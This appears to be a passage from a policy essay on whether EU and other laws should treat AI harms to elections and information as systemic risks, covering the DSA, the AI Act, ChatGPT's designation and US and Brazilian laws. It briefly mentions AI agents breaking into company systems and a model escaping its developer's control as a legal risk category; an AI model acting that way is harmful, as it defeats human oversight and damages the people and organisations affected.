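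More testing will not supply the missing threshold. The limit of 10,000 misleading answers in the worked example is arbitrary. A stricter provider could choose 1,000, and a laxer one could argue that anything better than a web search is acceptable. Somebody has to make that judgement, and there are good reasons to prefer a public body to the company that wants to release the model. The other specified risks involve similar judgements, though, such as how much help with a cyberattack is too much, which nobody has derived from data.

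Harm that depends on context is the hardest to deal with. De la Fuente and colleagues tested most models through developer interfaces, and with single questions. They describe their results on false claims about elections as an encouraging best case, because a longer conversation might lead a model to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. A test of the bare model would be even further from what voters see. One response is to test the technology where people use it, with people who know that setting. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) piloted this kind of "sociotechnical" testing with election experts, and the Code's requirement to reproduce realistic conditions of use allows for it.

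Those who would count unreliable information as a systemic risk can also point out that the Code accepts estimates in words, so the assessment is at least possible. But a company that knows its error rate and its audience can give a more precise, numerical estimate.

A better reply is that harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list despite the same problems. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the Code's third draft, complained that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, and that there was no scientific consensus on how a company could prove it had been diligent. It suggested moving manipulation to the optional list, along with loss of control and CBRN weapons. Treating manipulation and unreliable information consistently could therefore mean making both compulsory or both optional. But a false deadline is easier to measure than manipulation,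 because a tester can check a chatbot's answer against the official one without thousands of paid participants.

The digital rights group CDT (2024) argued that the first draft favoured theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood over harms to fundamental rights that were already supported by evidence. It would be strange to leave out a risk because its measurements are imperfect while including others that have hardly been measured. But CDT accepts that severity counts as well as likelihood, so a rare catastrophe can still belong on the list.

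Monitoring after release fills some of the remaining gaps by showing how many people ask, in which languages and about what. It works best for a company with its own chatbot, and hardly at all for a model that people download and run themselves. Even such a company sees the conversation but not what the user did on election day. To learn that, researchers would have to survey voters afterwards, or compare turnout and rejected ballots in places where a chatbot gave a false rule with those in similar places where it did not.

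The objection is stronger against the other harms to information. A political lean cannot be checked against an official answer, and any choice of neutral ground or reliable source invites the charge that a company or a government is deciding what is true. For the loss of news outlets, a provider can count how many readers it sends to publishers, but it cannot test before release whether a regional newspaper will close three years later.

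## Whether platform law already covers the risk

The Code's drafters made risks to democracy optional in March 2025, arguing that other laws fit those risks better. For elections and information, the most important is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. If the DSA already makes companies look for the same harms, a second assessment under the AI Act might add little except paperwork. The DSA covers a good deal, but how much depends on how people access the model.

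### The DSA's list of systemic risks

The DSA's strictest duties fall on very large online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and on very large online search engines. A service is very large if at least 45 million people in the EU use it in an average month. Under Article 34, the company that runs it must assess four groups of systemic risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, which include media freedom and pluralism
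- harm to civic discourse, electoral processes and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

The company must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, and have an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

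Article 34 of the DSA names harm to elections as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. They treat a covered service's false answers about voting procedures as a risk to electoral processes, and its false statements about a person as a risk to fundamental rights. Neither risk has to be worse in advanced models than in simple ones to count under the DSA.

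The DSA lists systemic risks but never defines the term, and Hacker and colleagues cite critics who fear that this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. The recitals also give little detail on elections, apparently because member states disagree about what platforms should do about political speech. The DSA therefore counts harm to elections as a systemic risk but doesn't settle how much of it a company may accept.

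| | DSA, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Company that runs a very large platform or search engine | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| What brings a company in | 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission |
| Elections | Named in the article | Named only in a recital |
| Link to the most advanced technology | Not required | Required |
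| Impact on the Union market | Not required | Required |
| Typical spread | From user to user | From the model to the products built on it |
| Outside checks | Annual audit, data access for researchers | Evaluators under the Code, reports to the AI Office |

How a harm spreads often shows which law suits it. A forged recording of a candidate spreads from user to user, so a large social network has to deal with it whichever tool made it. The DSA is clearly the better fit for that case. It fits less well when a provider has trained a model to favour one party, because most of the products that inherit the model's bias are neither platforms nor search engines.

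The DSA also has a firmer basis than the AI Act for addressing the closure of news sites, because it names media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that an assessment of ChatGPT should cover how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. OpenAI would not need to show that this harm is specific to its best models. It could still reply that many companies contribute to publishers' loss of readers, and neither law resolves that difficulty.

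### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms the same day, bringing the number of services under these rules to 28. *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI had counted an average of about 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold for designation. This count excludes people who only chat.

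The DSA defines a search engine broadly, as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers some questions by searching the web, and called it a "hybrid service". In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026), a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers this defensible, partly because many people use chatbots as search engines. Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to be treated the same way once they pass the user threshold.

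The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists electoral processes among the risks that OpenAI must assess and mitigate by January 2027. By then, OpenAI must also set up an independent compliance function and give regulators data on demand. It recently announced that advertisers will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so its assessment will have to cover the advertising system. It must also publish a repository of the ads.

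Researchers may gain the most. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives them no such right. For instance, a research team could request the number of people who asked ChatGPT about voting rules in the week before an election, which outsiders have so far had to guess.

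Mast points out that no penalty follows automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline. The Commission would have to decide whether to act. OpenAI could also challenge the designation in court, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs.

### Search and conversation

ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may not cover everything people do with it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, drawing on a Politico report, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when the same person discusses with it whom to vote for.

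The Commission set a precedent for such a division when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service. Lawmakers wrote the DSA for services that carry other people's content. In Mast's view, search engines were already a special case under that logic, and chatbots are even more of one because they write content themselves.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 could be read more broadly. It covers the "related systems" of a service, which could include the chat function. Even if the chat function is not a related system, they argue, the article lets regulators look at how the design and training of the underlying model affect the information users receive.

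The broader reading makes more sense in practice. A person who asks when postal ballots are due may not notice whether ChatGPT has searched the web or answered from what it learned in training. Answers without a search also tend to be worse, as the American tests of voting questions suggested. If the DSA covered only searches, it would miss many of the least reliable answers, and OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often. A searches-only rule would also miss most persuasion by chatbots, because a chatbot can argue with a voter for weeks without searching the web.

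According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The Commission had not published the text of its decision when Mast commented on it two days after the announcement. OpenAI's first risk assessment may therefore be the first clear sign of how far the duties extend.

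The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Stan argues that applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's output was someone else's content, which might have suited OpenAI.

### The election guidelines

The DSA gives little detail on what a company should do before an election, so the Commission published guidelines in March 2024 on how very large services can reduce risks to electoral processes. The guidelines already advise services to label deepfakes. The European Commission (2024) also tells companies to pay particular attention to fundamental rights when they take measures to reduce these risks, since removing too much political content also harms an election.

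Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that the French president wanted stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states (*Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*). On 10 November the European Commission opened a consultation on revised election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, which ran for less than two weeks. The Commission gives the rapid development of generative AI as a main reason for the update (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). Under the draft, it would ask large platforms and search engines to deter the manipulation of information, make their recommender systems safer, adapt to new kinds of AI and better protect political candidates.

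The more specific the final text is, the more useful it will be for chatbots. "Adapt to new kinds of AI" could mean labelling fake videos, which matters mostly to social networks. It could also mean that ChatGPT should link to the election authority whenever someone asks how to vote, and that OpenAI should test the answers in every official language. If the guidelines are vague, OpenAI would have to make these choices itself for the French presidential election in spring 2027, a few months after its duties begin.

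### Recital 118 and the Digital Omnibus

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses the overlap with the DSA. A model built into a very large platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk management rules. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

The presumption is strongest for the harms that campaigners most want the AI Act to cover. The DSA names elections but not biological weapons or loss of control. OpenAI could therefore argue that its DSA assessment covers ChatGPT's effects on voters, and limit its AI Act work to weapons and cyberattacks.

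That argument would have limits. A recital cannot cancel a duty in Article 55. The presumption also covers the model only insofar as it is part of the large service. OpenAI sells access to its models to other companies, and an assessment of ChatGPT does not examine what those companies build. Recital 118 also does not make clear what happens when a search engine runs on another company's model. The search company can assess its own service, but this does not seem to be a reason to release the model's provider from assessing the model.

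Recital 118 also undermines the bolder claim that harms covered by the DSA fall outside the AI Act. The recital's presumption that a company has fulfilled its AI Act duties only makes sense if the company has those duties. The recital is better evidence that lawmakers wanted to avoid duplicate work.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, touched on the same overlap. According to Hacker and colleagues, Recital 15 of the Commission's November 2025 proposal strengthened the DSA's priority and left advance investigations of AI inside large platforms and search engines to the Commission's DSA team. Such a recital affects which officials look first, but not whether Article 55 covers a risk. The adopted Omnibus did not change the definition of systemic risk.

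White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes. That role appears to include large platforms, rather than leaving them to the officials who enforce the DSA. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) describes a draft procedure for fines that applies to operators of platforms as well as models. The AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

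### Bans, high-risk systems, labels and political advertising

The AI Act has other rules that bear on elections, outside its chapter on general-purpose models. Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The European Partnership for Democracy thinks this could apply to some systems that analyse voters' data to target them with political messages. But somebody would have to show that the system directly caused significant harm. Researchers can measure a chatbot's average effect on thousands of people, as the persuasion experiments indicate, but can rarely prove that it changed a particular person's vote.

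The list of high-risk systems includes AI *intended* to influence an election or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvassing route. A campaign's persuasion chatbot would qualify, but a general assistant not designed for politics probably would not, even if it influenced far more voters. The European Partnership for Democracy doubts that authorities could prove intent for a tool with many uses, such as an image generator.

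The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, but the labelling rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-made content. Organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) lists the exceptions, including satire, minor editing, and text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

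Anthropic has responded by putting an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after that date, worldwide. But Kovalchuk notes that a screenshot or a change of file format can break the record of where content came from. Foreign governments and anyone who runs a modified open model can also use tools that don't comply with the rules.

A label would not solve the other problems even if it stayed attached to the text. It shows where the text came from but not whether it is true, so a watermarked text can still give voters a false deadline. People also seem to find a chatbot almost as persuasive when they know it is an AI.

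The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers campaigns rather than technology. It requires advertisements to carry a label and disclose who paid for them, and it restricts the use of personal data to target voters online. It would apply to a party that paid to send voters personalised AI messages. It applies poorly to a chatbot that gives a wrong answer or has an unintended political lean, because nobody has commissioned a message.

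### Where the other laws leave gaps

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered the drafters' argument in detail while the Code was still under negotiation. It accepts that the other laws matter but denies that they cover all the risks from general-purpose models. The DSA binds a model's provider only if that company also runs a platform or search engine with at least 45 million users. ChatGPT's designation has since closed part of this gap for the most popular chatbot, but the rest of the argument still holds.

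The DSA's strictest rules apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, so some chatbots are too small to be covered. A high threshold makes sense for a law about reach, but this one counts users across the EU, and most elections are national. A chatbot used by everyone in the Netherlands would have about 18 million users, far below the threshold. User numbers also don't show how accurate a chatbot is. Claude answered voting questions less accurately than ChatGPT in the American tests, but only ChatGPT has been large enough for designation.

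Developer interfaces, through which other companies send requests to a model, create a second gap. A newspaper can connect a model to its archive, and a campaign can use one to write thousands of text messages. Neither product is a very large platform, so the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks does not apply. If the campaign's messages appear on a large social network, the DSA applies to the network but not to the model's provider. It may not apply to anyone if the messages are sent as ordinary texts.

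This problem is worse with open models, because the developer has no service to assess once people run the model themselves. The DSA can then only limit how the results spread. If the model is advanced enough, the AI Act requires its provider to assess the risks before release. Neither law requires developers to assess systemic risk for the small models that many forgers use.

The last gap concerns faults that arise in training. Suppose a model favours one party because of its training data. A search company that uses the model can add a filter or an instruction, but it may be unable to inspect the data or retrain the model. CDT makes a similar point about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which require a company to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by giving users adequate technical information. The draft Code also did not require providers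 to pass on much information about training and testing. Responsibility would then move to companies that know less about the fault and have less power to correct it.

Even where the DSA applies, a company may pay too little attention to risks from its own system. An early analysis of the first published risk reports, cited by CDT, found that platforms focused on user behavior and paid less attention to the design of their own services and algorithms. The same focus would be a serious weakness in an assessment of ChatGPT, because the company's own system writes the answers.

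These gaps matter most for risks that may also fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. If that definition requires a risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models, it may exclude false voting information. The DSA still covers false voting information in ChatGPT's search answers, but perhaps no company has a duty to assess the risk when a smaller chatbot gives the same false answer.

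CDT is less convincing when it treats every gap in platform law as a reason to put the risk on the Code's compulsory list. For example, a lower DSA threshold for services that dominate one country would address small chatbots more directly. But no change to platform law would address a fault that a provider builds into a model and passes on to hundreds of unrelated products.

### A joint assessment

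Hacker and colleagues propose combining the two laws' assessments into a "reciprocal risk analysis" when a company builds AI into a large platform or search engine. The company would examine how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which risks arise only from the combination.

Their example of the last kind is Grok, which people used to produce sexual images of others without their consent on a massive scale on X. A test of the image model alone could have shown that it was able to make such images, but not how quickly they would spread when the tool was part of the social network where people posted them. An assessment of X without Grok would have missed how easy they were to make.

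The same reasoning applies to wrong answers about voting. Model testing under the AI Act can measure how often a model gives them, and studies of how people use the service under the DSA can measure how many people ask about voting.

Mast suggests a similar split, in which the AI Act covers risks in the model and the DSA covers risks in the service as people use it. This would be fairly simple for OpenAI, which runs both the model and the service. It could write one analysis of election risks for ChatGPT and use it to meet its duties under both laws. Since the Commission enforces both, its two teams could agree on what the analysis should contain. A shared analysis would also address the complaint that overlapping risk assessments waste effort and slow innovation.

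Assessing the risk would be harder if one company ran the search engine and another supplied the model. The search company would need test results that the provider might regard as trade secrets, and the provider would need usage data that the search company might not want to share. Hacker and colleagues do not set out a procedure for this. The Commission could collect the information from both companies and combine it itself, but that would shift much of the work to a regulator with a small staff.

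A joint assessment would also leave out models that no large service uses, because there would be no DSA assessment to join. The AI Act alone would have to cover the risk from those models.

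## Policy arguments: priorities, free expression and the protection of democracy

When a company builds someone else's model into a small product, neither platform law nor the AI Act clearly requires anyone to examine the information the product gives voters. Legislators could close that gap by amending Article 3(65) or passing a separate rule. They could also choose to leave it open, and some people who would prefer that are as worried about democracy as those who want a new duty.

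### Damage that is hard to reverse

The broadest argument for including democratic harm concerns a society's ability to correct its own mistakes. It has four premises:

1. Societies discover and correct serious mistakes through elections, courts, the press and public debate.
2. If these institutions weaken, other dangers last longer, including dangers from AI.
3. Some of the damage is hard to reverse, because whoever gains from it may also gain control of the courts, the press or the electoral rules.
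4. Advanced AI models can contribute a good deal to such damage.

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) defend a version of the view that the law should treat democratic harm as a systemic risk even when it kills nobody. They argue that existing rules concentrate on harms to individuals and on separate technical dangers, and so miss the slow erosion of democratic procedures. They want regulators to make the health of democracy their main goal. Their list of seven democratic risks includes "systemic democratic fragility", in which interactions between AI models set off a chain of institutional failures.

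The second premise should interest even people who care mainly about biological weapons. In a hypothetical example, a country corrects nine in ten serious technological failures before they do lasting damage. If a weaker press and less reliable elections reduce that to eight in ten, the number of failures not corrected in time doubles, whatever kind they are.

The third and fourth premises are weaker. Most bad election results last for one term or less. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, and the country voted again the following May. Lasting damage usually requires a government that rewrites electoral law or takes over the courts, which politicians can do without AI. Nobody has shown that AI has decided an election. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their framework may not capture a loss of civic trust, and that researchers still have to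 test their severity score on real failures.

The argument therefore applies to some harms more than others. Someone who loses a vote because of a false deadline can vote next time, but a region that loses its last newspaper may never get another, and it also loses the people most likely to notice the next mistake. Treating irreversibility as one factor among several fits the evidence better than assuming that every democratic harm is permanent. Brazil's original AI bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), took this approach. It listed harm that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" as one of nine criteria for adding a kind of AI system to the high-risk list, alongside factors such as the number of people affected.

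### What only the providers control

In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, the Athens law professor Panagopoulou (2025) objects that an oligopoly controls almost every stage of AI development, from computing infrastructure to training data, with minimal public oversight. These companies' models answer political questions for large audiences, and readers cannot see when a company changes the answers. If democracies should hold companies accountable for that much influence, providers should have to examine and explain their models' political effects.

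Panagopoulou also worries that AI gives everyone the average of existing knowledge and so standardises how people see reality. This could happen even if every answer were accurate, and it would still reduce information integrity as the OECD defines it.

One reply is that people can switch to another chatbot, and that very few rely on chatbots as their main source of news. Another is that expensive duties may entrench the largest providers, which can spread the cost over more customers. Concentration also makes the companies useful to governments, because an official who wants to influence what millions of people read may need to pressure only three or four companies. Concentration is therefore a reason to oversee the companies, but also to be careful about who oversees them. Panagopoulou recognises part of this difficulty, warning that entrenching one view of events can itself steer voters.

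A risk assessment can at most show what a dominant provider does with its influence, and would not make the market less concentrated. Competition law could reduce concentration more directly, as could AI enterprises owned by their workers or users, an alternative that Panagopoulou discusses.

A more practical reason to give providers duties is that nobody else can retrain the model. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that takes the providers' side, disputes this reasoning for manipulation. It argues that manipulation depends heavily on how a company deploys the model and usually appears only once someone has built the model into a product. It recommends moving harmful manipulation to the optional list because the AI Act already bans manipulative systems.

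That reply works when a search tool retrieves a wrong deadline, but not when the model learned a political leaning in training. The argument from control therefore justifies a duty to look for faults that originate in the model, but not responsibility for everything that happens downstream.

The last argument for inclusion is that companies will not pay for this work unless they have to. The California legislature reached that conclusion about catastrophic risks, finding that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks but not all had reported consistently or sufficiently, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The experts who advised the state called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute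 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Commercial incentives are probably even weaker for harms to democracy. A company whose model helps cause a disaster can expect lawsuits, but almost nobody can trace a lost vote to a chatbot. Customers will pay for accuracy, which is the best counterargument, but only where they can recognise errors, and some may even like a hidden political lean. Commercial incentives also work against news sites, because a good answer keeps readers in the AI product. OpenAI stopped its voluntary tracking of persuasion and resumed once the Code required it, which also suggests that commercial incentives are weak here.

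### Scarce attention and expertise

Supporters of a short list of risks point out that few people can assess an advanced model well. They argue that each added risk takes some of those people's time, and that a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would be worse than a distorted election, so the list should include only dangers as severe as the first two. *Key Considerations* makes the first part of this argument, that capacity is limited. It refers repeatedly to "finite" resources for risk management and notes that few outside experts can assess systemic risks in models.

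CDT Europe also stressed limited capacity when it asked the Code's drafters to put documented harms before speculative ones. It counted discrimination, invasions of privacy and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults among the documented harms. Its speculative harms included weapons, cyberattacks and a "loss of trust in media" from large-scale disinformation, which it called fuzzily conceptualised. An organisation can therefore want fundamental rights on the compulsory list without wanting disinformation there. CDT Europe's doubts about cyberattacks have become hard to defend, since AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026.

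Checking a model's answers about postal voting in Portugal and judging whether it would help someone make a pathogen require largely different expertise. Hiring election experts would cost a provider money but would not necessarily weaken its biology team. Testing answers about voting is also cheap compared with testing for biological weapons, because the questions are harmless and the correct answers are public.

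The regulator's time is scarce. If the AI Office divided its 36 evaluators equally among the four specified risks, each risk would have nine people. Adding a fifth risk would reduce that to about seven. The people at a company who decide whether to release a model also have limited time, and a long list of risks may lead them to treat every entry as a formality.

This is a good reason to rank risks, but a weaker reason to leave one out. The law could require a full assessment with outside evaluators for biological weapons, but only a standard test and a short report for false voting information. The argument for exclusion also needs the premise that even light work on elections would reduce safety by more than the work is worth, and neither *Key Considerations* nor CDT Europe tries to show that.

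### Power over lawful speech

According to the free-expression argument, false information can damage democracy, but a duty to reduce it may do more damage. Most false or misleading political speech is legal, and people disagree about what is false. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for doing too little about a systemic risk, but not for having a model that refuses too much. A cautious company will therefore suppress some lawful speech, and the officials who judge its efforts will gain influence over what it suppresses.

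CDT Europe feared that the Code's first draft would lead providers to "over-censor" legitimate expression while looking for falsehoods. It called what counts as harmful disinformation "highly contingent and uncertain" and said the answer often depends on a person's ideology. Panagopoulou, who supports action against political deepfakes, similarly asks who would control news and on what principles.

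The danger grows if officials abuse the power. A government accused of stuffing ballot boxes could call the accusation disinformation that threatens the electoral process, and ask each provider how it plans to reduce the risk. A single national government would find this difficult in the EU, because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But the Commission's members change, and a country that copied the law might give the power to a minister.

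In one respect the problem is worse for chatbots than for social networks. When a network removes a post, the DSA generally requires it to give the user a reason, and the user can object. Someone who receives a bland answer from a chatbot usually cannot tell whether the provider trained the model to leave something out, and so does not know whether there is anything to object to.

Supporters of a duty reply that a model's answer is the company's own product, and that correcting it does not silence anyone. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders made this point during the debate on Brazil's AI bill. Barbosa said that information integrity meant making systems more reliable, and that it should not be used to force platforms to moderate individual content, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024).

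The reply is convincing when a chatbot gives a wrong date for an election, but less so when someone uses the chatbot to write a speech, a satire or an angry letter, because a refusal then restricts that person's expression. People also have a right to receive information, including claims that most experts reject. Even a duty of reliability requires someone to decide what is accurate whenever the facts are in dispute.

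Another reply to the free-expression argument is that providers would keep their power over speech if the law stayed as it is. A provider already decides what its model will say about abortion, migration or a war, and it can change that decision overnight. A badly written duty would add the government's influence to the company's, but a well-written one could reveal the company's choices without letting an official make them. The free-expression argument is therefore much stronger against a duty to suppress content than against a duty to disclose those choices.

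CDT Europe proposed reducing the danger by preferring safeguards that do not depend on what a text says. For example, a provider can notice that one customer is requesting 50,000 nearly identical messages in the names of different invented people, and stop the requests without judging the politics. This works against organised manipulation but does not address a model's own errors or political lean, which appear only in the content.

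### Vague duties and compliance costs

A company that cannot tell when it has done enough to comply may write long documents to protect itself, or make its model refuse borderline requests. Neither response helps voters much, and refusals deprive people of useful help, such as a summary of a party's programme. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised the problem of vagueness when she signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, in December 2025. She wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

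Hochul objected to the drafting but signed the bill after the legislature agreed to clarify the text. That suggests the usual answer to the vagueness argument, which is to write a better definition. Vagueness counts against regulating a subject only if no clear definition is possible. That may be the case for "disinformation", but a deadline can be clearly defined.

*Key Considerations* lists specific costs and proposes making outside assessment optional, limiting reports to confirmed incidents, and testing only in the languages a provider claims to support. It says companies lack good tools for measuring risks in languages other than English. Some of these changes would save money with little loss of safety, but the language limit would be a mistake for election information. A model can answer in Maltese even if its provider never promised that it would, and the provider could avoid testing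 those answers by leaving Maltese off its list of supported languages. Excluding near misses from reports would also be harmful, because a false election deadline that someone catches in time warns the provider of a problem before it misleads voters.

The cost depends on the duty. In the worked example of postal ballots, the provider collected 2,000 answers in each language, which comes to 48,000 for the EU's 24 official languages. A large company could generate these in an afternoon. The main expense would be agreeing the correct answers with electoral authorities in 27 countries and keeping them up to date. Google or OpenAI could manage this, but it would be a heavy burden for a small open-source developer. The cost argument therefore supports a threshold based on size or a shared set of questions that one public body maintains.

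### Laws that count deaths and damage

American states have chosen clarity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

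- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

None of the five invented test cases comes close to meeting the definition. If a forged recording of a candidate set off riots that killed 60 people, the deaths would still fall outside it, because the model followed a user's instructions, did not escape anyone's control and did not help with a weapon. If an AI agent broke into a voter database on its own, that would be a cyberattack, but it would count only if it also caused the required injuries or damage.

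The law also excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the level reading of the EU's definition, because both depend on what the model adds. The exclusion would rule out most false election claims that a chatbot repeats from a website.

California's law is one that companies can understand, and it gives no official a say over political speech. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state left aside more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. American legislators also had less freedom than European ones, because the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

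The narrow definition did not satisfy the whole industry. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor vetoed in 2024. Yet TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a California Assembly analysis. That analysis cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to recent changes. Leaving out democracy may therefore win less agreement than its supporters expect.

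New York reached nearly the same result. Its legislators' bill used the term "critical harm", but technology companies pressed the governor to soften the bill, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert by the firm Wiley. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could add detail without new legislation.

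Both laws could still face a federal challenge. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Laws that name democracy

Brazil's original AI bill of May 2023 was meant to protect "the democratic regime" as well as individuals, and one of its principles was to prevent systemic risks from both intended and unintended uses of AI. The version that reached the Senate in December 2024 defined information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate knowledge in time to promote free expression.

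It also defined systemic risk much more simply than the EU does. DataGuidance summarises the definition as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on "individual and social fundamental rights". The definition does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and it has no requirement about a market. A false voting deadline given to millions of people would meet this definition far more easily than it meets Article 3(65).

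The duties that would have given information integrity practical force did not survive. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe two deletions by the senator in charge of the bill, Eduardo Gomes, who cited the need to guarantee freedom of expression:

- Risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism had been a criterion for identifying new high-risk uses.
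- Developers of generative AI would have had to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to information integrity, among other things, before selling their systems.

Gomes also added an article under which only a specific law may regulate the circulation of online content where this could affect free expression.

The bill kept information integrity only as a principle. The news site Brasil de Fato quoted Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, as saying that the deal had removed a rather confused provision without harming the principle. André Fernandes, who directs a research institute in Recife, thought that the cuts watered down the text but might have little effect, since information integrity was still one of the bill's foundations. That seems optimistic, because a court deciding whether a company must assess this risk would see that senators had considered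 such a duty and removed it.

Brazil's position is thus now close to the EU's. The bill mentions democratic harm in its statement of aims but creates no clear duty to assess it. It still imposes duties on general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk, which the Senado Federal, the upper house, says include technical documentation and intelligible instructions. Harms to information might be covered again through these duties, as harms to fundamental rights.

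None of this is law yet. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March (Senado Federal). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had talked to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In November the bill was still before the Chamber (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

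The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further in naming democracy. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to seek to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions, and to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Because it is a treaty, it binds states, not companies. According to Digital Watch's *RSF urges countries adopting CoE's AI Framework to avoid self-regulation*, Reporters Without Borders praised the convention's progress but criticised it for letting each state choose self-regulation for the private sector, which would allow chatbot companies to write their own rules.

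| Law | Harm it names | Duty on AI companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments; report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Defined largely as in California | Transparency duties, with further rules from a state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
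| Brazil's AI bill | Effects on fundamental rights, with information integrity as a principle | Documentation for models with systemic risk, but no separate duty on information integrity | Before the Chamber of Deputies |
| Council of Europe convention | Harm to democratic institutions and public debate | None directly; each state decides | Open for signature since September 2024 |

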